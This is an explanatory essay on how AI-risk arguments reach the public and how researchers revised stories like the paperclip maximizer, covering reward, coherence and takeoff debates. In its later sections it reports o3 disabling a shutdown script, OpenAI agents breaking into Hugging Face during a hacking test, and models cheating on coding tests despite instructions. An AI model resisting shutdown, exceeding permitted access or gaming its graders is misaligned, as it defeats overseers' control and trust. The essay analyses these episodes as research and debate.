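Minutes and emails don't measure whether an argument persuaded anyone. A small test by the research group AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, came closer, though it used written arguments instead of videos. The researchers polled about 570 members of the American public in four rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and then gave their estimate again.

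At first the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, 21 or more would have lowered it only about once in 160 tries. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

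Counterarguments therefore seem to have reversed the direction of the average change. The evidence is rough because the researchers compared separate rounds and didn't randomly assign people to a version. They also found that answers depended on whether people used a slider, buttons or a text box.

One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute substantially to making music, was a decoy. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third in how compelling people found it. Admiring comments under a video may be just as poor a guide to whether it changed anyone's mind. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that it had lowered them, because the experts it cited put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started at an average of 24%.

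A video-maker who presents the objections fairly may thus leave viewers less worried than before, at least if nobody answers them. Soares answered the objections on stage at his Harvard event and the audience's estimates rose, but that audience had chosen to come. Leaving out the objections does little to help recruit researchers, because a machine-learning student will soon hear them from colleagues. Miles's habit of answering them in advance is a large part of his appeal to such people.

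### Researchers or citizens

For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors to AI safety focused on elite institutions, which supplied people to AI companies, universities and government. The mass-audience videos are largely a deliberate change from that strategy. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, according to its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, so it needs voters and politicians more than it needs researchers.

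Abramovitch's message weight shows how the two aims can conflict. In his example, a funder whose preferred message is "change your career" might give a video calling for a pause a weight of only 0.5. A viewer who concludes that only a ban can help has a reason to campaign and perhaps a reason not to study alignment.

AI in Context falls between the two. It belongs to a careers organisation, but Messinger wrote that her team was first finding out whether it could make good videos and wasn't yet focusing on the right audience. She had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything afterwards. She guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. The first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so by that guess, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

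Even a tiny rate of recruitment could make such a video worthwhile. If one view in a million led to a career switch that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the 8.9 million views by December 2025 would have produced about nine new researchers, at a cost of roughly $18,000 each. Nine people would be 1.5% of the estimated technical field in 2025. No survey of viewers could detect a rate that low, so surveys can't settle whether such videos are worthwhile.

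Evidence from people in the field is also thin. Trazzi has met "quite a few people" on training programmes and at safety organisations who discovered the subject through his podcast, which has a small, specialised audience. No comparable estimate seems to exist for Kurzgesagt, Species or AI in Context. The 2024 EA Survey predates AI in Context, whose first video came out in July 2025, and students who watched it then may still be finishing their degrees.

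The videos' effect on public opinion is no easier to isolate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI gained as much importance to American voters in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. The rise followed Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation over the dangers of AI, and came some weeks after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Years of videos may have prepared people to take such news seriously, but the polls don't show how much the videos contributed to the rise.

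Some useful data would be easy to collect. With a separate link for each video, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and ControlAI could count how many visitors from it went on to apply for advice, take a course or send an email. Training programmes could ask applicants which videos they had watched before they first considered the field. Neither method would show what people would have done without the videos, but 80,000 Hours could test that. It announced its first video to a newsletter list of 500,000 people. It could announce the next one to a random half of the list and compare how many people in each half applied for career advice or alignment training over the following two years. As with Samin's books, this would measure the effect of being offered the video, and only among people who already knew the organisation.

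## How researchers revised the popular thought experiments

In most tellings of the paperclip maximizer, the best-known story in the field, somebody gives a machine a foolish order and the machine carries it out literally. Developers can't write such an order into a modern neural network because AIs are, in Palisade Research's slogan, grown and not programmed. Researchers therefore had to work out how much of the argument depended on the order, and some concluded that the popular versions had taught the wrong lesson.

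### Paperclips and squiggles

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom listed ways a superintelligence might differ from people and gave making paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal, without explaining how a machine would come to have it. Later in the paper, he said such a goal could come from a team of programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", so he was treating the goal as something people choose and may choose badly. He also recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, so that a friendly one would stay friendly.

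Yudkowsky used the example the same year, in a post on 11 March 2003 to a mailing list for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He described hostile AIs that we would admire only for their computational intelligence, which they devote entirely to making infinitely many paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral outlook.

An early version of *Paperclip Maximizer*, on the wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, credited Bostrom with the idea. A later version credited conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and the current one credits Yudkowsky's message.

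In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip maximizer story. Some time between September 2020 and April 2023, LessWrong's wiki editors renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and added a note with his explanation. In the version he says he intended, developers train a machine for some goal other than making paperclips, but it ends up with the goal of making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like them. He also discussed the danger at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*.

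The vacuum cleaner that learned to seek out rugs, when its engineers wanted clean floors, shows how this could happen. If it could reshape the world, it might make whatever its network registers most strongly as a rug, using as little material as possible, instead of filling houses with ordinary rugs. The result might be a speck of fibre that no person would recognise as a rug.

| | Popular paperclip story | Squiggle story |
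|---|---|---|
| What the developers wanted | Paperclips | Something useful |
| What the machine wants | Paperclips | A pattern linked to reward during training |
| Where the mistake lies | In the objective | In what the network learned |
| Kind of failure | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
| What would help | A better objective | A way to check or shape what a network learns |

A newcomer who has learned the popular story may choose to work on writing better objectives, whereas the squiggle story suggests studying training and looking inside networks.

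It is less clear that the squiggle story was the original one. The 2003 message doesn't explain how the machine got its goal, so it fits either version, and Bostrom's paper supports the popular reading. In the LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023), the original poster pointed out that Bostrom's book, Miles's stamp collector and Urban's posts had all spread the version that Yudkowsky called a misunderstanding. Someone else wondered why Yudkowsky had waited more than a decade to object.

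Critics of the new name said that the paperclip and squiggle stories are different ideas, so one can't simply replace the other. The paperclip story is a good first lesson, and nobody expects it to come true. The squiggle story is a prediction about what a real system would do, and one critic had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely than any other strange outcome. The paperclip story is still in use. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog post by Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, presents it as a thought experiment about poorly specified AI, then suggests that a world committed to making paperclips might be surprisingly rich.

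### Must a capable system maximize anything?

Both stories assume that a very capable machine will try to get as much of something as it can. Many people in the field defended this assumption with coherence arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can give up resources and get nothing in return. Suppose a robot prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, it will swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, but has spent three cents.

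Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. This seems to lead easily to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will maximize some goal, and so will seek resources.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground twitching perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to a history of the world if the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 otherwise. This robot threatens nobody. So we can't predict anything about what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

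Losing pennies in a cycle of trades doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent, because expected utility theory allows an agent to care about whole histories as well as final results. For example, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited an inconsistency in their preferences.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, when the practical question is which behaviour is likely. She also distinguished what an observer can excuse from what happens inside the machine. In her example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought.

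An outside observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence perfect. But if the bot wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it is working against itself. Its makers have a reason to correct this, and so does the bot if it can notice the problem and change. The corrected bot would probably want much the same things and pursue them with less waste. Grace thought this process would rarely produce a creature that only wants to twitch. She didn't conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

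The popular argument leaves out a premise, that the machine has preferences about outcomes. Training often makes this true. When engineers reward a program for results, training weeds out versions that go round in circles, because they score badly. Shah himself later thought that this kind of training would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who told Urban that the nanobot scenario belonged in the same category as zombies, raised a different doubt in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get superhuman abilities from a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a chip. The collection might outperform any human organisation without containing any single agent with long-term goals.

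The best reply to Drexler is the commercial argument in Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025). Personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work "better", at least in the short run, when their makers let them act on their own. So Drexler may be right that companies could build AI that doesn't act on its own, but wrong about what they will choose to build.

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AIs will have drives of their own. In Field's survey of 111 people, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that we could always turn it off.

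### Does reward become the goal?

Specification gaming is easy to misdescribe as a machine that wants its reward. In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that this confuses the developers' tool with the system's motive. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a program tries an action and the training software then changes the network according to a rule like this:

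new settings = old settings + step size × reward × (the change that makes the action more likely)

If the robot vacuum picks up dust and gets a reward of 1, the training rule makes it more likely to pick up dust next time. If it stands still and gets a reward of 0, nothing changes. The robot needn't know that the rule exists. Reward strengthens whatever was happening in its network when it did well, which might be an interest in dust, in rugs, or in the sound of grit in the hose.

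On Turner's view, a robot that understood its own sensor wouldn't automatically tamper with it. It would judge tampering by what it already cared about, much as someone can know that a drug is intensely pleasant and still refuse it. If Turner is right, a machine that seizes control of its reward is only one of many possible results, and developers who choose rewards carefully might produce a machine that cares about something close to what they wanted.

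One reply is that training can reinforce an interest in reward like any other. In another 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra argued that a system that understands how people train it may score best by working out what its graders will approve of. Each time this reasoning leads to a high score, the training rule makes the system more likely to reason that way again. Turner's point also applies less well to programs that predict the reward of each possible plan and pick the highest, because their designers built reward into how they choose.

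The evidence since then partly supports each side. Recent models reason about graders, as OpenAI acknowledges in its document on GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. That is close to what Turner's critics would predict.

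The best evidence for Turner's account is Anthropic's finding that changing the training instructions removed most of the wider misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat. If the models had just learned to pursue reward, the wording of the instructions should have mattered much less. The effect of the reward seems to have depended on what the model understood itself to be doing when it earned it, as Turner's account suggests.

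### Does understanding refute the literal genie?

Language models made stories about machines that take requests too literally less convincing. If someone asks a chatbot how a small factory could make more paperclips, it interprets the request roughly as a person would, and is likely to suggest a faster wire-bending machine and ask about the budget.

In a 2023 LessWrong post called *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that earlier writing by Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had presented it as very hard to get a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as a person does. GPT-4 could already do much of this, since people could describe a plan to it and get a sensible verdict. Barnett concluded that one part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than the MIRI writers had implied, and that they should say so.

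Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly well and act on other goals. Bensinger had made this point in a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In his book, Bostrom took the same view of the machine that paralyses faces into smiles. Barnett answered that his claim was about whether people could get a good judge of outcomes out of a machine and use it, and that he wasn't accusing them of predicting stupid machines.

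In 2003 Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. He assumed that a superintelligence would already exist, but today's models can already do a fair amount of this. That gives researchers a useful tool while the systems are still weak enough to correct. For example, one model can check another's plans before anyone carries them out.

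A judge that works well on ordinary plans may still fail against a system that searches for plans the judge will wrongly approve. For example, a simulated hand fooled human judges by hovering between the camera and the ball. The difference between understanding and caring also shows up in current models. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes cheated on Anthropic's impossible coding problems even when told not to, though it presumably understood the instruction. Barnett's side can fairly answer that a plain request nearly halved the cheating, which wouldn't have happened with the genie.

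### The shoggoth

In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two language models as shoggoths, shapeless creatures covered in eyes and tentacles from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. Tetraspace labelled one GPT-3. The other represented the same model after training on human feedback, and it wore a small smiley-face mask. In Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, an older species makes the shoggoths as servants, and they eventually rebel. The picture spread widely among AI researchers and company staff.

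The joke describes how developers make a chatbot. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing. The resulting network can continue a sermon, a recipe or a murderer's confession equally well, and has no settled manner. The mask stands for the much shorter training that follows, which rewards answers people like and produces the polite assistant.

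The image implies that the friendly manner is a small addition to something much larger, that nobody knows what the larger thing is like, and that it is alien. Text prediction is by far the larger stage of training in a model like GPT-3. Users have talked chatbots out of their rules, and some models behaved worse in general after learning to cheat at coding, which suggests that the effects of later training can be lost. Much is also unknown about what happens inside these networks, though researchers have made some progress.

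Alienness is the weakest of the three claims. A network that has learned to predict human writing must represent a good deal of how people think, so it may be less strange than a mind built from scratch. The network may also have no hidden wishes. Some researchers describe it as a simulator that can play any character in its training text, which would make it meaningless to ask what the creature behind the mask wants. If the assistant character decides what the system does, then training that character matters a great deal, even if it is only a mask.

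Like the squiggle story, the shoggoth drawing shows a system that nobody designed in detail. But unlike the squiggle maximizer, which has one definite and permanent goal, the shoggoth has no obvious goal. The drawing gives newcomers an accurate idea of how chatbots come about, but it doesn't explain why one might seek power.

### What became of the four popular claims

Researchers still accept the orthogonality thesis, but they rely on it less than they used to. A footnote in LessWrong's entry now allows that human-like values might emerge on their own if some version of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, held in practice. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking minds at random from all possible ones, and the thesis doesn't predict the result of that training.

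Researchers now apply instrumental convergence more narrowly, to systems that pursue outcomes over a fairly long period and can model what could stop them. Shah's twitching robot has no use for resources, and neither does a translation service that keeps no memory of a document after translating it.

There is now some evidence from real systems. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the model was clearly told that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The original behaviour matches what Russell predicted of his coffee robot, though sceptics can argue that the model was only confused about which order to follow. It seems likely that models can reason their way to self-preservation from an ordinary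 task, and that clear instructions can still override it.

The Hugging Face break-in can also be read in two ways. By METR's account, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into an outside company, and they did it as a means to something else, as the thesis predicts. But OpenAI had set them a hacking test, so they were already looking for ways into computers, and their purpose was to do well on that test. The episode is good evidence that capable agents will use forbidden means to reach a short-term goal, but much weaker evidence about whether they have long-term goals.

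The literal-minded optimizer, such as Urban's Turry, is no longer a good picture of how a finished language model reads a request, but it is still a fair picture of what a badly chosen objective can do during training. The training software adjusts the network according to the reward, even when the reward doesn't match what the developers meant. CoastRunners and the cheating coding models are examples.

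The claim that takeoff would be sudden has changed most. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years". In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for a slower takeoff, which he defined by economic growth. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *AI 2027* describes a faster takeoff than Christiano's, but one that still takes months.

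Many people now think the case for concern doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. LessWrong's entry includes a version without one, in which society hands over more and more to machines until the first borderline general AI takes control of the rest with some fairly narrow trick. A slow takeoff would give people more warning, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would save them.

### Nielsen's objection to the rogue machine

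Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped found the field of quantum computing, thinks that even the improved stories focus on the wrong thing. In his view, the danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever uses it. He begins with the example of a doomsday cult member who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan, recruited trained scientists in the early 1990s and tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen cites, it had enough sarin nerve agent to kill over four million people.

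Nielsen thinks that aligning models to refuse dangerous requests won't hold, because armies and open-source developers will want systems without limits, and because safeguards are cheap to remove. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. The deeper question is whether physics and biology allow some cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". If one exists, a superintelligence would help people find it sooner, whether or not any machine ever went rogue.

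He concludes that people who hear the popular stories fixate on whether a machine could escape control, find that hard to believe, and then dismiss the whole risk. In a footnote he says this is particularly true of the paperclip problem, and gives Steven Pinker as an example, who is otherwise quite sympathetic to worries about existential risk. A participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion had made the same complaint, that people who rightly reject the scenario may conclude that AI isn't a serious danger.

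Nielsen's second conclusion is harder for the field to accept. He argues that the stories send well-meaning people into alignment work, which makes AI systems easier to sell and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities. He would rather see more people work on defences and institutions that the market doesn't pay for. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom started from similar worries and reached nearly the opposite view. He feared the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, thought a friendly superintelligence could protect us from it, and concluded that people should build one as soon as possible, with great care.

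Readers of Nielsen's essay on LessWrong made some good objections. One was that control matters even if it isn't the root of the danger, because people can agree on who builds superintelligent systems and what for if they can control them, and need a completely different plan if they can't. Another was that an aligned system might refuse to develop technologies that our institutions can't handle. A third was that a rogue system wouldn't need a recipe for ruin, since it could run the power stations and farms until people depended on it and then stop.

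Nielsen's claim about persuasion has less support than his claim about technology. One irritated psychologist and a general impression don't show how many people the paperclip story puts off. The University College London survey, in which malicious use was the most common worry, fits his view that misuse is easier to believe in, but it doesn't show that anybody rejected the larger risk because of the paperclip story. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

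## Researchers' first contact and their later work

Nielsen worried about the people whom popular stories put off. Some researchers who joined the field have said that such stories attracted them, and their accounts are detailed enough to compare what first interested them with their later work.

### Six routes into the field

Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks to find out how they work. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was about 14 when he came across "this really good Harry Potter fan fiction", presumably *Methods of Rationality*. It led him to effective altruism and to reading about AI safety. The arguments seemed reasonable to him, but he didn't act on them for a very long time.

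About seven years later, he was finishing a maths degree at Cambridge and had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. A careers call with 80,000 Hours annoyed him because the adviser kept telling him to do AI safety. But the adviser also put him in touch with researchers. They were sane people with respectable jobs, he could follow their research, and he began to see AI safety as a possible career.

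The pandemic made a master's degree less attractive to Nanda, so he took a year out for three AI safety internships, reasoning that he could always go back to finance. He didn't much enjoy any of them, but he finished the year convinced that the problem was real and that he could help. Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, offered him a job, and Nanda fell in love with the field.

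Victoria Krakovna got involved in the rationalist community as a graduate student and became convinced there that AI safety mattered. She says in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna* that this also led her to co-found the institute. She met AI researchers at its events, which led her to move her thesis towards machine learning.

Rohin Shah began his PhD working on program synthesis, in which software writes programs to match a description. According to his introduction on the Machine Ethics podcast, he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was really important and moved to Russell's centre in Berkeley at the start of his fourth year. Shah writes in his EA Forum profile that he ran effective altruism groups at two universities, so the movement is a likely source of his concern.

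In 2023, a Meta employee who couldn't find a single introduction to the whole case for AI risk spent two months writing one, *A gentle introduction to why AI might end the human race*. They said writing it convinced them to move to a team working on generative AI safety. Some colleagues who read an early version said they were switching to alignment too. The employee didn't say how many, and a company's generative AI safety team may spend much of its time on problems other than alignment, such as offensive output.

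The table adds Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, the two engineers from the 2018 podcast episode.

| Researcher | First contact | What led to the work | Time between | Later work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Harry Potter fan fiction | Meeting researchers, then three internships | About seven years | Interpretability at Anthropic and DeepMind | Interview with 80,000 Hours |
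| Victoria Krakovna | Rationalist community | Organising events and meeting AI researchers | Not given | Specification gaming and power-seeking, at DeepMind | Profile by the Future of Life Institute |
| Rohin Shah | Probably effective altruism | A move to Russell's centre | Not given | Learning what people want, then safety work at DeepMind | Machine Ethics and Shah's profile |
| Daniel Ziegler | Effective altruism | A reading list from Dario Amodei and six weeks of practice | Not given | Learning rewards from human judgements, at OpenAI | 2018 podcast interview |
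| Catherine Olsson | Friends who worried about AI | Wanting a more collaborative job than her PhD | None, as most of the concern came later | Engineering at OpenAI and Google Brain | 2018 podcast interview |
| Meta employee | Not given | Writing an introduction | Not given | A generative AI safety team | *A gentle introduction to why AI might end the human race* |

Only Nanda traces his interest to a particular popular work, which contains almost nothing about AI. Nanda, Krakovna and Ziegler became concerned about AI, then had contact with working researchers, and then took jobs in the field, whereas Olsson took the job first.

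Researchers' qualifications also varied. In 2018 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, advised listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to get a PhD in machine learning if they could, because his team most needed people with that training. A few years later, Nanda was working at Anthropic without a PhD. He now tells people who share his old doubts to start immediately, since there are more training programmes and jobs than when he began. The hiring review from spring 2026 suggests that competition has grown faster than the number of jobs.

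Conversations may have influenced even Bengio, the most prominent convert. In a LessWrong comment, Krakovna gave "a lot of credit" for his change of mind to someone called David, who often discussed alignment with Bengio while doing a PhD. She almost certainly meant David Krueger, who studied in Montreal, where Bengio works. Her account is second-hand, and Bengio may remember it differently.

### Why the stories are hard to trust

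Researchers usually tell these stories years afterwards, and the stories change with the occasion. *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, which Nanda wrote while he was at Anthropic, begins his story in his final year as an undergraduate and doesn't mention any fan fiction. Both versions may be accurate, since the earlier one was about forming opinions and he gave the later one in answer to a question about his career. But someone classifying entry routes would give Yudkowsky no credit based on the earlier version and would probably put him first based on the later one.

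The publisher can also affect how a researcher's path is told. A written profile of Nanda from 80,000 Hours concentrates on the careers call and ends by offering the reader free advice. Nanda agrees that the call helped, but he also credits the pandemic, the arrival of GPT-3 and an offer from Olah that he calls lucky, and he says he could easily have ended up in finance. Other teenagers may have read the same story, found the arguments just as reasonable and taken the trading job, but nobody interviews them about that choice.

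### What carried over into the research

Nanda has said that he first thought advanced AI was scary because intelligence is powerful and clever people were worried. Later he gave inner misalignment as one reason, since a network that learned the wrong goal in training might have a reason to seek power. His argument still ended with instrumental convergence, but he could now explain where the bad goal would come from. He added that he was still taking a lot on trust, including that advanced AI would come from deep learning.

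Nanda's best-known early research has little to do with either version. On AXRP (2023), he discussed a small network that learns to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network first memorises its training examples and gets new sums wrong, then much later, and quite suddenly, gets them right. Nanda worked out that it had learned a general method based on sines and cosines, using ten directions in the network's internal activity.

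He could then delete those ten directions and see how much worse the network did on the examples it had been memorising. Early in training, the deletion made little difference. Later it hurt performance more and more, which showed that the network was coming to depend on the general method. This gradual change came before the network's sudden success on new sums.

Bostrom and Urban warned of machines whose abilities leap without notice, and Nanda had found a tiny case in which anyone who knew where to look could see the leap coming. Filan, the host, asked whether this could help people foresee rapid changes in general. Nanda conceded that his team had to understand the finished method before they could track its growth, and that they couldn't say how much growth would bring on the leap. He also wanted to test such ideas on at least 20 well-understood mechanisms from real language models,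 but said researchers had three at the time.

Krakovna kept more of the original argument. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%, and her main worry was misaligned AI that seeks power. She said her view rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, although she had compiled the field's best-known list of AI systems that follow badly specified objectives literally. That behavior is only part of what she fears. On LessWrong, she conceded that one of her arguments made a strong assumption about how training selects goals, and said she hadn't meant it to apply to language models.

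Shah kept working on the question but was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the answer. For his PhD he worked on AI that can help people without knowing at the start what they want, which is close to Russell's second principle. He did that work at Russell's centre, so he would have learned the framing there whatever he had read before. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he made an extremely rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists. The remaining 10% would still be an excellent reason to work on the problem.

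In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah described alignment, or something a little broader, as the bottleneck to releasing useful products. The popular books present alignment mainly as a way to avoid disaster, whereas Shah was describing something a company needs before it can sell its models. Nanda has gone further, saying that safety work that doesn't improve a model at all is probably bad safety work, because the purpose is to make models do what people want.

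Nielsen distrusts alignment research for a similar reason, since anything that makes AI easier to sell will speed up its development. Nanda answers that companies left to themselves fix problems late and in a hurry. The standard fix, adding more training examples of good behaviour, often works, but he doesn't expect it to work against a model that deceives its developers. If safety researchers have prepared other methods by then, the company can use them. Nanda may be right about this and still be speeding up AI. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm deceptive models would do and how much sooner they would arrive, which neither he nor Nielsen can measure.

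In their essay, the Meta employee relied partly on the old stories and partly on GPT-4. They stressed that developers had neither programmed nor predicted many of the model's abilities, which people found only after training. They also used the paperclip maximizer. When a LessWrong reader objected that the example originally meant something else, the employee replied that it still helped to explain outer misalignment to beginners.

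### Seventeen experts on what the field got wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people in AI safety, including Nanda, Filan and Krueger, between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews covered how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the field had made. The counts below are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview and people who didn't mention a view may still have held it.

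Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the standard story of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, had argued that reward is not what trained systems aim for. He said language models had not turned out to be "literal genies", and that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality, which she thought had about a 5% chance of doing permanent damage.

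Others still accepted the conclusion but imagined it coming about differently. Filan's best guess was that AIs would build an economy that barely needed people, and that at some point it would stop making sense for humans to be in charge. He imagined people confined to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps in Australia. His scenario doesn't require AIs to attack suddenly or turn people into paperclips.

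Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, in particular Yudkowsky's essays and *Superintelligence*. Turner cited Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning would lead a machine to seize control of its own reward. Jamie Bernardi said that early writers had expected an agent to reason its way to general intelligence, while the abilities of current systems come from vast amounts of training data. He suggested that if such a system sought power, it might have learned to do so from people. That would still be dangerous, but developers would look for the cause in the training data as well as in the system's goals.

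Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, saying that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of his interview, he thought the best research was all empirical. Adam Gleave agreed that the field had needed more evidence, but warned against relying too much on experiments, because testing today's models can't show what a much more capable one would do, and someone still has to reason about that.

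Two people also complained about off-putting jargon, and the report's examples include "HPMOR", the abbreviation for the story that first interested Nanda. So references to a work that draws some people in can make the field seem cliquish to others.

When asked which research would help most, six people chose mechanistic interpretability, though two others spoke against it. Four chose testing models from the outside for dangerous behaviour. *Superintelligence* and Urban's posts would have done little to prepare a reader for either answer.

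The author chose people partly for diversity of opinion, which probably makes the field look more divided than it is. MIRI's absence makes it look less divided, because several interviewees criticised the institute and none of its staff were available to reply. Everyone interviewed already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. The interviews ended before METR and Palisade Research reported that leading models cheated on tests and disabled a shutdown script. Interviewees who wanted more evidence now have some, and it may have changed their views in either direction.

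### Borrowed conviction

Four of the 17 thought that too many people in AI safety adopt the opinions of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many "don't even realize they're deferring". A good explainer can make this worse, because people may come away with a strong feeling that the danger is real and a memory of a vivid story, but no argument they could defend.

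A LessWrong writer talked individually with about 75 participants in five fellowships, mostly on AI governance, and reports that a large fraction couldn't make the case for AI risk without appealing to authority. The writer thinks new fellows now typically absorb the prevailing mood, pick a project and produce a paper, which the programmes reward. The writer admits to fitting this description and is less sure that it applies to technical researchers, having met fewer of them.

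The writer compares this with chemistry, where a researcher can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry matters, because the subject is mature and experiments soon expose mistakes. In AI safety the basic questions are still open, so someone who doesn't know why alignment might be hard can't tell whether their project addresses the difficulty.

One reader replied that the case is easy to reconstruct. If people build something smarter and cheaper than themselves that can learn and copy itself, they will lose control to it, as chimpanzees lost control to humans. The reader said that anyone with a rough grasp of evolution or colonial history can follow this. Others immediately disputed it, and one argued that people understand their own long-term interests in a way that animals don't, so an aligned AI could explain the options and let them choose. The first reader's argument is short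 and easy to remember, and it doesn't rely on the paperclip thought experiment, but it assumes that nobody can control something much smarter than themselves, which is the point in dispute.

Nanda's earlier post could almost be a reply to the LessWrong writer. As he entered the field, he kept hearing that he must form his own view and not work on something merely because smarter people thought it important. He took this to mean that he had to decide, alone and before graduating, whether AI risk was real and which research was best. The pressure nearly made him give up. It eased partly because a researcher at OpenAI told him about starting without clear views and forming them gradually on the job.

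Nanda says understanding starts with borrowing other people's reasoning. He would ask researchers how their work reduced the risk from AI, repeat the answer in his own words and let them correct him. Eventually he could compare several people's reasoning and drop the parts he disagreed with. He compares this to a PhD, which takes years to give someone an independent view of one narrow topic. Whether AI threatens humanity is a harder question than most thesis topics, so a fellow shouldn't be faulted for not settling it in three months.

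The two partly agree. The LessWrong writer concedes that understanding may grow out of research and wants programmes to make more room for it, while Nanda recommends spending an hour writing out the full case for AI safety and then arguing against it. He suggests that researchers spend about a tenth of their time on such questions over the long run, and more at the start of their careers.

Nanda also gives a reason for sometimes adopting a view one isn't sure of. If ten good researchers hold ten different views, and a newcomer thinks each has a 10% chance of being right, the newcomer will get more done by picking one researcher at random and working wholeheartedly on that person's ideas than by trying to act on all ten views.

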